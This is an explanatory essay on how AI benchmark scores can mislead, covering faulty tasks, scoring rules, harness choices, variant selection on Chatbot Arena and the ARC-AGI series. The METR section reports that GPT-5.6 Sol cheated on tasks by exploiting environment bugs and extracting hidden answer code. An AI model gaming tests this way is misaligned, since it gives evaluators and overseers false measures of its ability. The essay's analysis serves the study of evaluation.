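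In January, Epoch AI found faults in two Tier 4 problems and adjusted the scores, according to the changelog in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. In May, it announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of all FrontierMath problems. People then checked the flags, and the new version of 12 June, described in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, addressed errors in 42% of the problems. In Tier 4, Epoch AI corrected 12 problems and removed seven, which left 43, including two public ones.

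Scores on the new and old versions are not directly comparable. GPT-5.4 Pro's record of 38% in March corresponds to 18 of the 48 private problems. If none of the 19 faulty problems could have earned a point, the model solved 18 of about 30 sound ones, or roughly 60%. Some of the later rise in scores could therefore have come from fixing the test.

In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected set, the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* This score is consistent with solving 40 of the 41 private problems. The model then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

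Results on the problems held back from OpenAI give no sign that contamination raised the score of the earlier model, GPT-5.4 Pro. The model solved seven of the 28 Tier 4 problems that OpenAI could see (25%) and 11 of the 20 that the company could not (55%). Epoch AI did not find the difference statistically significant, but a leak would have produced the opposite pattern. The same comparison would add little for GPT-6 Astra, which failed only one of 41 problems and therefore at most one that OpenAI had not seen.

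That is good evidence of mastery of problems like those in Tier 4, whose answers a program can check, but weaker evidence of ability in mathematical research in general. In Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős*, models have to prove or disprove 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026, and a proof-checking program verifies the result. GPT-6 Astra solved two of them (3%) with a budget of $300 per problem. The low score doesn't show that it is worse than human experts, since no mathematician had solved the problems.

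The new benchmark follows advice that El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, attribute to Ofir Press, one of the creators of SWE-bench. He recommends making a benchmark so hard that the best models fail nearly all of it, and El Filali and Bedar suggest a starting score between 0.1% and 10%. This leaves room for improvement, but such a test can hardly rank models at first, because a difference of one or two problems could easily be luck.

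### Why people find the defects late

OpenAI examined SWE-bench Verified 18 months after its release, citing slow progress in the top scores. A public warning about SWE-bench Pro came within a day, but OpenAI did not withdraw its recommendation until about five months later, when the best score was above 80%. Epoch AI found the first two faults in FrontierMath Tier 4 while scores were still low, and repaired the benchmark about three months before declaring it saturated. Epoch AI could make the repairs itself, whereas OpenAI did not control SWE-bench Pro.

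People have a stronger reason to look for faulty tasks when scores are high, because those tasks then make up a larger share of the failures. Suppose 82 of 500 tasks are faulty and impossible to pass. A model that scores 40% fails 300 tasks, of which 27% are faulty. A model that scores 80.9% fails about 95, of which around 86% are faulty. The faulty tasks can then dominate the comparison of two strong models.

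Stronger models also make it easier to find problems in benchmarks. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) used an AI agent based on Claude Opus 4.7 to inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The agent read the instructions, the answer key or tests, and any software that came with the task. It classified each problem as minor if someone with enough expertise could work around it, or major if it made the task unsolvable.

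The agent reported a major problem in 25.7% of the tasks and only minor problems in another 15.1%. The rates varied widely by subject.

| Subject | Tasks | Share with a major problem |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 3,060 | 13.2% |
| Coding | 5,041 | 14.1% |
| Retrieving information | 2,210 | 17.1% |
| Agents and tool use | 3,337 | 20.6% |
| Images and other media | 8,330 | 24.7% |
| Science | 3,233 | 25.7% |
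| Professional work | 1,160 | 38.4% |
| Medicine | 4,014 | 41.5% |
| Safety and alignment | 3,900 | 42.2% |

Wang and colleagues suggest that the rate depends on how complicated the environment and the grading are. The answer to a mathematics problem is usually one number, while a safety benchmark often needs another model to judge a long reply.

The agent reports some false problems and misses some real ones. When experts checked 56 of the major problems it had reported on 12 leading benchmarks, they fully agreed with 73% and at least partly agreed with 91%. In a separate comparison, an older model given records of earlier attempts found 14 of 21 faults that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2, a test of computer use through typed commands, had independently decided to fix. The low rate for mathematics may be an underestimate, because an agent may not be able to tell when the official answer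 to a research-level problem is wrong. Epoch AI's slower review of FrontierMath found errors in 42% of problems.

Removing the tasks with reported problems raised average scores by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, and changed some models' rankings. The higher scores alone are weak evidence that the tasks were faulty, because removing hard but sound tasks would also raise scores. The expert checks are better evidence, because experts fully confirmed 92% of the 25 major problems they examined on SWE-bench Verified.

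### Joining old and new benchmarks

Saturation makes it hard to compare models released years apart. According to Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI*, benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. A model from 2023 scores near zero on the newest tests, and companies rarely run a model from 2026 on the oldest ones, so the two may have no useful score in common. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is an attempt to solve this problem by putting many benchmarks on one scale.

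Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. They give every model m a capability C and every benchmark b a difficulty D and a slope α, and assume that

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

The function σ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50% on it. If the slope is steep, a small gain in capability takes models from nearly 0% to nearly 100%, so the benchmark saturates quickly. Ho and colleagues choose the values of C, D and α that best fit all the known scores. They had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark.

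A small example shows how this joins two tests. Let both slopes be 1 and set the difficulty of the old benchmark to 0.

1. Model A scores 50% on the old benchmark, so its capability is 0.
2. Model B scores 88% on the old benchmark, so its capability is 2.
3. Model B scores 27% on the new benchmark. This puts its capability 1 below the new benchmark's difficulty, which is therefore 3.
4. Model C scores 73% on the new benchmark. This puts it 1 above the difficulty, so its capability is 4.

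Models A and C never took the same test, but they can be placed on the same scale because model B took both tests. Without such a model, the scores would fit any difficulty for the new benchmark equally well, which is why Ho and colleagues left out models with results on three benchmarks or fewer.

The method also assumes that one number can describe what a model can do. Suppose the old benchmark tests general knowledge, the new one tests mathematics, and model B is unusually weak at mathematics. If model B scores 12% on the new benchmark instead of 27%, the benchmark's estimated difficulty rises from 3 to 4, and the estimate of model C's capability rises from 4 to 5, even though model C hasn't changed. Testing many models on both benchmarks reduces this risk, unless they all share the same weakness.

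Ho and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is false but defend it as a useful simplification. On benchmarks with more than 25 results, their formula accounted for an average of 71% of the variation in scores. It was less accurate where companies specialise. Claude models beat its predictions on SWE-bench Verified but fell short of them on GeoBench, which involves images, while Google's Gemini models showed roughly the opposite pattern.

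The assumption can still determine which model ranks first. In the September 2026 figures listed in Epoch AI's *AI in math*, GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the general index. On the separate index for software engineering, Claude Fable 5.1 leads by 167 to 164. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* documentation cautions that these separate indices cannot show long-term trends in their fields. Epoch AI's *FAQ* says that index values are meaningful only for comparing models.

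Epoch AI has since moved to a Bayesian version of the method, which handles uncertainty more naturally. Its *Overview* puts the number of benchmarks at 41. More benchmarks help, but combining them cannot recover the information lost when some of them saturate. In a toy model of the index, *A benchmark is a sensor* gives an estimate for a hypothetical new AI model with an uncertainty of 0.75 points. If the AI model instead scores 95% on the benchmark, near the top of the curve, the uncertainty grows to 4 points.

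Faulty tasks cause another error. The formula assumes that scores can reach 100%, but Ho and colleagues acknowledge that errors in a benchmark can lower the maximum score. On a benchmark with a slope of 1, a score of 80.9% puts a model 1.4 units above the benchmark's difficulty. If the maximum is actually 83.6%, as it may be for SWE-bench Verified, the same score puts the model 3.4 units above it. When models score near a maximum that the formula doesn't account for, the index can make them look weaker and closer together than they are.

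Ho and colleagues also used the method to look for a change in the speed of progress. They estimated that the best models improved by 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and by 0.69 units a year afterwards. That is 1.95 times as fast, just short of the doubling they had set as their threshold. When they tried the method on simulated data without any acceleration, it falsely detected one 38% of the time on average. They recommend using it only to flag a possible acceleration for further study.

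## How evaluation choices change reported progress

Ho and colleagues' index combines scores produced by other people, who had already decided how to mark answers, which attempts to count and how much computing to allow. These decisions can change a model's score, or which of two models ranks higher, even when every question is sound and no answers have leaked. Sometimes disclosing these decisions is enough, because readers can then compare scores produced under the same settings. In other cases, the score would not support the claim under any settings, so the claim has to change.

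### Sudden jumps and the scoring rule

Around 2022, researchers described "emergent abilities" that small language models lacked and larger ones seemed to gain abruptly, at sizes nobody had predicted. This worried people who work on AI safety, because a larger model might gain a dangerous ability without warning. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued that the scoring rule had produced many of these jumps.

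Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose that a correct answer has L tokens and that a model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. If the scorer gives credit only when the whole answer is right, the model's expected score is

P(exact match) = p^L

For an answer of ten tokens, steady improvement on single tokens looks like this:

| Accuracy per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Exact match |
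|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2.0 | 11% |
| 85% | 1.5 | 20% |
| 90% | 1.0 | 35% |
| 95% | 0.5 | 60% |

From each row to the next, the average number of wrong tokens per answer falls by 0.5, but exact match rises by 9 points, then 15, then 25. Small tests exaggerate the effect. A model that gets half its tokens right would match a ten-token answer about once in 1,000 attempts, so it would probably score zero on 100 questions and appear to lack the ability completely.

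Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation on the GPT-3 family, using multiplication of two-digit numbers and addition of four-digit numbers. Exact-match scores jumped as the models grew. When the researchers instead counted the tokens they would have to change to correct each answer, the same outputs improved smoothly with model size. With more test questions, even the smallest models scored above chance on exact match.

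The researchers also examined BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, and found that more than 92% of the claimed jumps occurred under just two scoring rules, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy. That figure is weaker evidence if most of the tasks used those rules anyway. The stronger evidence is that jumps in Google's LaMDA models disappeared when the researchers rescored the same tasks with the Brier score, which measures how much probability a model gives to the right option. They also created a jump by counting an image model's reconstructions as successes only if the error fell below a cutoff.

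Several later papers reply that some jumps survive a change of measure.

- *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) followed models through training on MMLU and C-Eval, two multiple-choice benchmarks. Performance began to improve only after the models' training loss (their average error in predicting text) fell below a threshold. This held for the Brier score and the probability of the correct answer as well as for accuracy.
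- *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared models trained from different random starting points. Their results on addition fell into separate clusters, even under a continuous measure based on the model's worst token.
- *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports breaks that appear together in several continuous measures.
- *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, lists tasks such as modular arithmetic and French–English translation where the jumps remain. It also criticises the formula that Schaeffer and colleagues used to detect jumps, which divides the total range of scores by the typical step between models. Four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% get 85/10, or 8.5, which is too low to count as a jump.

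These replies do not directly contradict the 2023 paper, since Schaeffer and colleagues said that models might still have emergent abilities and that only some of the earlier claims were mirages. The evidence refutes the general claim that changing the measure always removes a jump, but the original criticism still applies wherever researchers tried only exact match.

Researchers can fix this problem by publishing the raw outputs, so that anyone can rescore them. Researchers who claim that an ability appeared suddenly should name the measure they used. Exact match may still be the right measure for some uses. A bank can't use an account number with only nine of its ten digits correct, so for the bank the jump in usefulness is real even if the model improved smoothly.

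### Half the work, or a fifth of the tasks

The same issue arises with agents that do office work on a computer. XLANG Lab's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) introduced a benchmark of 108 such tasks, which take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours. In one, the agent has to claim travel expenses by collecting receipts from email and a bank website, then adjust the claim when a new message arrives. The scorer checks an average of 27 points per task.

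If task i earns a score sᵢ between 0 and 1, and there are N tasks, the benchmark gives two results:

Partial = 100 × Σ sᵢ / N

Binary = 100 × (number of tasks with sᵢ = 1) / N

XLANG Lab ran several models with a limit of 500 steps. A model can issue several commands per step in the "batched" setting, but only one in the "single" setting.

| Model and setting | Binary | Partial | Output tokens per task | Cost per task |
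|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, batched | 20.6% | 54.8% | 224,000 | $72 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, single | 18.5% | 49.3% | 260,000 | $76 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, batched | 18.2% | 48.9% | 150,000 | $34 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, single | 13.9% | 49.1% | 151,000 | $36 |
| GPT-5.5, batched | 13.0% | 49.5% | 37,000 | $26 |

The best agent got more than half of the available credit but failed to finish four tasks in five, and either result could be truthfully reported as its performance. The scoring rule also affects the ranking. With batching, Opus 4.7 is 5 points ahead of GPT-5.5 on finished tasks but slightly behind on partial credit.

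The formula p^L fits these results poorly. If an agent passed each of 27 checks independently with 55% probability, it would almost never finish a task. Opus 4.8 finished about a fifth of the tasks, so its successes must be concentrated in particular tasks. On the tasks it did not finish, it earned an average of about 43% of the credit. Better performance on single checks therefore need not produce the sudden rise in finished tasks that the formula predicts.

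XLANG Lab introduced partial credit because a pass/fail rule gives zero both to an agent that does nothing and to one that misses only the last step. Developers need to tell these apart when looking for faults. XLANG Lab published both scores, so readers can use the one that suits their purpose. But a company couldn't use the 54.8% partial-credit score to show that its agent can do half of office work, because an employer can't use an expense report that the agent never submitted correctly.

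### One model, three time horizons

Evaluators also have to decide which successes are legitimate. In June 2026, this decision changed METR's estimate of the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by a factor of more than 20. METR is a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and a model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs.

METR's method, as Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* and Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, explain it, has four steps:

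1. Collect tasks of very different lengths. The original set ranged from single steps of 1 to 30 seconds to research problems on which experts could make progress in eight hours.
2. Time human experts on the tasks, and treat longer tasks as harder.
3. Run the model on each task and record how often it succeeds.
4. Fit an S-shaped curve that relates the chance of success to human time, and read off the time at which the curve crosses 50%.

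Suppose a model's odds of success on a task are h/t, where t is the time a human needs for the task and h is the model's horizon. If h is 12 hours, the odds are 1 to 1 (50%) on a 12-hour task and 4 to 1 (80%) on a 3-hour task. The same model therefore has a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of 3 hours. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that neither figure is the time for which the model can keep running.

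METR (2026) counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested on the same harness, and got three estimates:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
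|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR did not consider any of these estimates a robust measurement. The highest is far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks, and discarding the attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

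The rule determines how the model ranks. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that at 11.3 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol is about level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. At 270 hours, it would be far ahead of both. If horizons double every four months, a common estimate of the trend, the difference between 11.3 and 270 hours equals about 18 months of progress.

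Counting cheating as failure assumes the model could not have solved the tasks it cheated on honestly, though it might have. Counting it as success treats finding a loophole as equivalent to doing the work. Discarding the attempts in which the model cheated assumes the remaining tasks are representative, which is doubtful if it cheats mostly on hard ones.

METR disclosed the rules and the results, but this still didn't produce a usable estimate. The claim being tested needs to be more specific. METR's standard rule suits a claim about permitted behaviour, such as "The model completes 11-hour tasks within the rules half the time." A claim about the most that the model could do if it followed the rules would need new runs in an environment without the loopholes. New runs with clearer instructions might also help, since METR says the prompt and task wording can affect how often a model cheats.

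In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) reports that METR estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so METR had little evidence to limit the estimate from above. Lee concludes that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration of early 2026 was real.

### Choosing the tests

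The choice of tasks in a benchmark can change which model ranks first. In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) ranked about 55 models by their average score on every possible selection of tasks from SuperGLUE, a set of eight language tasks. The 70 possible selections of four tasks gave six different winners. The order of the top three or top five models changed much more often, with almost 60 different orders among the 70 selections.

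The paper shows how easily researchers could choose favourable tasks, but not that they deliberately do so. Suppose two methods are equally good, and each has an even chance of winning on any of eight datasets. A researcher who picks four datasets in advance has a 6% chance of seeing their method win on all four. A researcher who runs all eight and then chooses which four to report has about a 64% chance of being able to show four wins, because their method only has to win on at least four of the eight.

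Dehghani and colleagues think the danger is greater in fields without an agreed set of tests, such as recommender systems, because researchers there have more freedom to fit the experiment to their method. An agreed set prevents that, but it is biased against methods that do badly on one of its tasks, because they get a poor average even if a user would never need that task.

The choice of tasks can change how agents rank even when the evaluator doesn't favour any of them. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) looked for small sets of tasks that would rank agents in the same order as a full benchmark, at lower cost. In the worst case, a random selection had a rank correlation of 0.54 with the full ranking. Tasks that nearly every agent passes or nearly every agent fails do little to separate them. Selecting tasks of middling difficulty worked better, with an average correlation of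 0.94 and a worst case of 0.87.

Reporting results on every dataset prevents selective reporting, but it doesn't make up for tasks that nobody included. METR's original tasks could all be scored automatically and involved no other agents, and few of them penalized mistakes. Witkin notes that METR acknowledged these differences from real work, but he thinks that because of them the graph provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace workers.

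METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also describes these capabilities as getting harder to measure. The update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in *MIT Technology Review*. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker on tasks that need judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of them useful.

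In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. He says that at an 80% success rate, the time horizon on OpenAI's real work grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's trend predict. Employees choose which work to give an AI system, so the mix of tasks may also have changed over those months. Still, anyone who uses a time horizon to predict job automation should limit the claim to well-defined software tasks or provide evidence from other kinds of work.

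### The best of ten identical models

A developer can also gain an advantage by submitting many versions of a model and publishing the best score. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) investigated this on Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site converts the votes into ratings. On the usual scale, a model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of their contests.

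Suppose a company submits ten equally good variants, whose scores differ only by normally distributed errors. The chance that one variant scores no more than x standard deviations above its true level is Φ(x), the normal cumulative probability, so the chance that all ten do is Φ(x)¹⁰. This equals one half when Φ(x) is about 0.933, or x is about 1.5. The best of the ten therefore typically scores about 1.5 standard deviations too high.

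Reporting only the best of several variants raises a model's rating by an amount that depends on how noisy the ratings are. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. The 95% intervals were about 21 points either way, so the standard deviation was about 11 points. With that much noise, the best of ten identical variants would score about 17 points above their true rating on average, and the best of 27 about 22 points above.

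Singh and colleagues' simulation suggests a larger advantage, but they describe it inconsistently. One passage gives a gain of about 100 points from ten variants, and another gives about 50 points from 20. These figures imply standard deviations of about 65 and 27 points. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note on the simulation, objects that the result depends entirely on the chosen variance. LMArena, which runs the site, puts the gain at about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*.

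A company's variants usually differ in quality, so part of the gain from choosing among them can be real. Singh and colleagues also submitted two candidate versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097. Developers often finish training with several candidates and have to pick one. LMArena says that helping developers find the best one is a good use of the site. This is a fair defence if the company releases the variant it tested and every competitor has the same opportunity.

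Singh and colleagues and LMArena disagree about whether all developers had the same opportunity to test unreleased models. Singh and colleagues found 27 private variants from Meta in the month before it released Llama 4, but none from academic laboratories. LMArena replies that its policy on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024, and that any developer could submit as many variants as the site had room for. Several of the paper's authors work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and LMArena has an interest in defending it.

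Llama 4 Maverick reached second place on the leaderboard in April 2025, which puzzled users because they did not find it that good. According to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, a press report, the ranked version may have been slightly different from the public one and "optimized for conversationality". If so, the rank could be accurate for the version people voted on and still not be evidence of how good the public version was. More votes would not fix this, and Meta would have had to test the public version or say that the rank applied only to the other one.

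Noise from choosing among variants is easier to correct. The votes a company used to choose a variant are biased, but later votes are not, so a score that combines equal numbers of both keeps only about half of the bias. LMArena said that when a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, it would mark scores as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes had come in. It had also defended its policy by saying that it publishes only the score of the model a company releases. The software developer Simon Willison objected that the company can still use the scores to choose which model to release and leave the other scores unpublished. Publishing the number of variants and all their scores would address this objection.

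### Practising for the test

Even without contamination, developers can raise a score by training a model on the same kind of task as the test. The model may learn the subject, the format of the test, or both, just as a student might from working through old exam papers.

Singh and colleagues measured this effect by training versions of a model on the same amount of data while varying the share that came from Chatbot Arena. They tested the versions on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 questions designed to resemble those on the site. As the share of Arena data rose from 0% to 70%, the win rate rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The benefit on other tasks was limited, so most of the gain seems specific to this kind of prompt.

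LMArena objects that a language model judges the answers in ArenaHard, while people vote on the real leaderboard. Singh and colleagues point out that ArenaHard scores have a 98.6% correlation with Arena ratings, but this correlation may not hold once developers train for one of the two tests. The experiment is good evidence that training can double a score on ArenaHard, but weaker evidence of how much it raises a score on the leaderboard.

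Fresh questions can expose contamination, but a lower score on them doesn't prove it. Suppose a model scores 86% on 200 public questions and 78% on 200 new ones. The new questions may be harder, as the new ImageNet photographs were. Models trained before the public questions appeared can serve as a control, since they can't have memorised those questions. If these older models also lose 8 points, the difference in difficulty explains the drop. If they lose only 1 point, contamination is the more likely explanation for the other 7. OpenAI's results on FrontierMath allowed a similar comparison, and GPT-5.4 Pro did no worse on the problems that OpenAI could not see.

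Testing models on fresh questions would not reveal whether they had practiced the task. A model that has learned the format will also do well on fresh questions in that format, so its score may not drop at all. Evaluators could instead give every model the same practice before the test and see whether the gap in scores remains, or test the same ability with a different kind of task.

When a developer discloses that it trained on data similar to the test, this helps readers less than disclosing a scoring rule, because they still can't calculate how much of the score came from that training. A customer whose work looks like the test may not care, since the model will do that work well. But a company that claims a general improvement in reasoning needs results on tasks it did not prepare for.

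### The harness and the effort

Comparisons between harnesses often change the model, the tools and the budget together. In a better-controlled comparison, XLANG Lab ran Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on OSWorld 2.0 at their highest thinking level, with and without batching. For Opus 4.7, batching raised the share of finished tasks from 13.9% to 18.2%, while partial credit fell by 0.2 points. For Opus 4.8, the share of finished tasks rose by 2.1 points and partial credit by 5.5.

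With batching, Opus 4.7 finished about five more tasks out of 108. If batching gained five tasks and lost none, chance alone would produce a result that one-sided about 6% of the time. The comparison suggests that batching helps, but a single run can't establish by how much. The gain is nearly as large as the gap between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in the single setting, so a company that ran its own model with batching and its rival's without could make a gap of about that size appear or disappear.

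Effort has a similar effect on rankings. Opus 4.8 with batching finished the most tasks, but it cost more than twice as much per task as Opus 4.7. Dividing cost per task by the share of tasks finished puts Opus 4.8 last of the three models, at about $351 per finished task, compared with $196 for GPT-5.5 and $185 for Opus 4.7. Developers have good reason to report results at maximum effort because these show what a system can do, which safety evaluators also need to know. But a customer with a fixed budget needs scores at that budget, preferably as a curve of score against cost.

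Other groups have run OSWorld 2.0 under conditions that differ from XLANG Lab's:

- *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) lets the agent type commands directly to the computer as well as click through the screen. The same Qwen model serves as the agent, the simulated user and the judge, whereas XLANG Lab used Claude Sonnet 4.6 for the last two. Model judgements make up about 11.5% of the benchmark's total score.
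- *RSIAgent* (2026) uses a later release and only the 82 tasks that work offline. One task failed during setup, and the researchers counted it as zero, which costs the agent up to 1.2 points.
- *Qwen-CUA* (2026) reports 21.2% of tasks finished and 53.3% partial credit for its largest model. It is ahead of Opus 4.8 by less than one task on the first measure and behind on the second.

All three disclose these details, and *RSIAgent* compares its method with a baseline on the same tasks, which is a sound way to show that the method helps. But disclosure does not make *RSIAgent*'s scores comparable with those of models tested on all 108 tasks. To claim that one system beats another, researchers have to run both under the same conditions or limit the claim to the combination of model and harness.

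### Mistake or deception?

A misleading score does not prove that anyone meant to mislead. The two figures for the simulated gain on Chatbot Arena look like a drafting error, since both appear in the same paper. Counting a failed setup as zero can only lower a reported score. METR's three horizons differ because the test broke down, and METR published all of them. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, but METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

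A claim is deceptive only if the people making it know the score does not support it and encourage readers to think it does. The size of the distortion is poor evidence of deception, because an innocent choice of scoring rule can double a score, while a deliberate choice among variants may add only a few points. A company's records of which results it saw before choosing what to publish would be better evidence, as would its response once someone pointed out the problem. In the Maverick case, users could have learned from a clear label beside the rank that they could not download that version. A note elsewhere would be evidence against an intention to hide the difference, but most people who saw the ranking would still have formed a false belief.

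## Claims that were tied to a test in advance

Outsiders rarely know which results a company had seen when it wrote an announcement. This matters less when someone states a claim publicly before the test. Since 2019, this has happened at least partly with a series of puzzles meant to show what AI still lacks, an argument about the limits of reasoning models, several sets of dated forecasts, and a trial of whether AI speeds up programmers. This section includes only cases that involved a stated claim, so it cannot show how common the practice is.

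### Puzzles that nobody has seen before

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet argued that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence. He wrote that a fair measure must account for what a system knew at the start, how much experience it has had, and how hard it is to generalise from that experience to the new task. *A Neural Affinity Framework for Abstract Reasoning* (2025) summarises his complaint that earlier progress amounted to "buying skill" with huge datasets and computing power.

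Chollet's own test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC, now called ARC-AGI-1), has 1,000 puzzles. Each shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require only basic ideas such as objects, numbers and simple geometry. Along with his definition of intelligence, Chollet gave an expectation that systems that depend on patterns from their training data should do badly on puzzles new to them. A score could refute that expectation, though not the definition itself.

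For years they did. In a three-month public contest in 2020, the winning program solved about a fifth of the hidden puzzles. *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) described the challenge as still "wide open", and *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023) warned that ARC might be too hard to reveal progress. In 2024 Chollet and the software entrepreneur Mike Knoop launched the ARC Prize, which offered more than $1 million and set a target of 85%. By then Chollet was arguing publicly that large language models mostly reapply memorised patterns, and that making them bigger would not let them solve really new problems. A high score by a language model on the hidden puzzles would be evidence against that view.

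In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on Chollet's ARC-AGI benchmark within the organisers' spending limit, and 87.5% with far more computing. Chollet called the result a breakthrough and wrote that o3 could adapt to unfamiliar tasks, which earlier language models could not. He also speculated that o3 searched among possible chains of reasoning, which would make it a different kind of system from the ones he had criticised. This explanation narrowed his earlier claim, and outsiders could not check whether it was right because OpenAI had not published how o3 worked.

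Chollet did not think o3 was generally intelligent, and he made a new prediction based on early data: o3 might score below 30% on the next version of the test, while a smart person could still score over 95%. ARC-AGI-2 came out in March 2025, and the version of o3 that OpenAI released scored about 3%. This was not the exact system Chollet had written about, but its score was far below 30%. The prediction was also less risky than it looks, since people who know what current systems find hard have a good chance of building a test those systems fail. Later models raised the best score on ARC-AGI-2 to about 95%.

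### ARC-AGI-3 and its two harnesses

The third version, released in March 2026, replaced the grids with small turn-based games that come without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and plan how to reach it. People can solve all of the games, but the best AI system at launch scored 0.5%.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, before the launch, the organisers hypothesised that an AI system might need many more actions than a person even when it solved a game. They had already tested about 500 members of the public, and for each level they took the median number of actions among the people who finished it. An AI system that solved most levels in fewer actions than the human median would refute the hypothesis.

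In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than this baseline on 96% of levels and about 52% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize acknowledges that its expectation now holds only for brute-force methods. Once the strongest models have figured out how a game works, they generally play about as efficiently as people.

That result came from one of two harnesses. In the Standard harness, every company's model gets the same simple interface and decides which notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that the model's developer designed. For Astra, these keep its hidden reasoning between requests and condense long histories. ARC Prize ran Astra on both at six levels of reasoning effort:

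| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

At maximum effort, changing the harness added 36 points. With the adapter, effort hardly affected the score, so the benchmark is saturated under those conditions but not under the standard ones. The adapter was also cheaper at every setting.

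The two columns are easy to mix up. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, although Sol had taken the test on the standard harness. TNW admits that it made the same comparison. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already described in July how two harness changes, retained reasoning and condensed histories, helped Sol.

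A company that wants to claim its product can play unfamiliar games may reasonably use the adapter, because customers can use those features too. ARC Prize keeps the standard harness for comparing models, and also believes that a future artificial general intelligence (AGI) should be able to solve the games with that harness. By that criterion, Astra's 62.7% counts against calling Astra AGI.

### Does a new version protect the old claim?

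A sceptic could see the series as a way to avoid ever being proved wrong, because each time AI systems master a version, the organisers publish a harder one and say that something is still missing.

ARC Prize says the series measures the "residual gap" between current AI and AGI, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, so the test has to change as the gap does. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, the organisation said that saturating the benchmark would not prove AGI, so its refusal to call Astra AGI rests on a position it took before the score. It points out that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world, and it is now considering tests of open-ended innovation and of AI systems that improve themselves.

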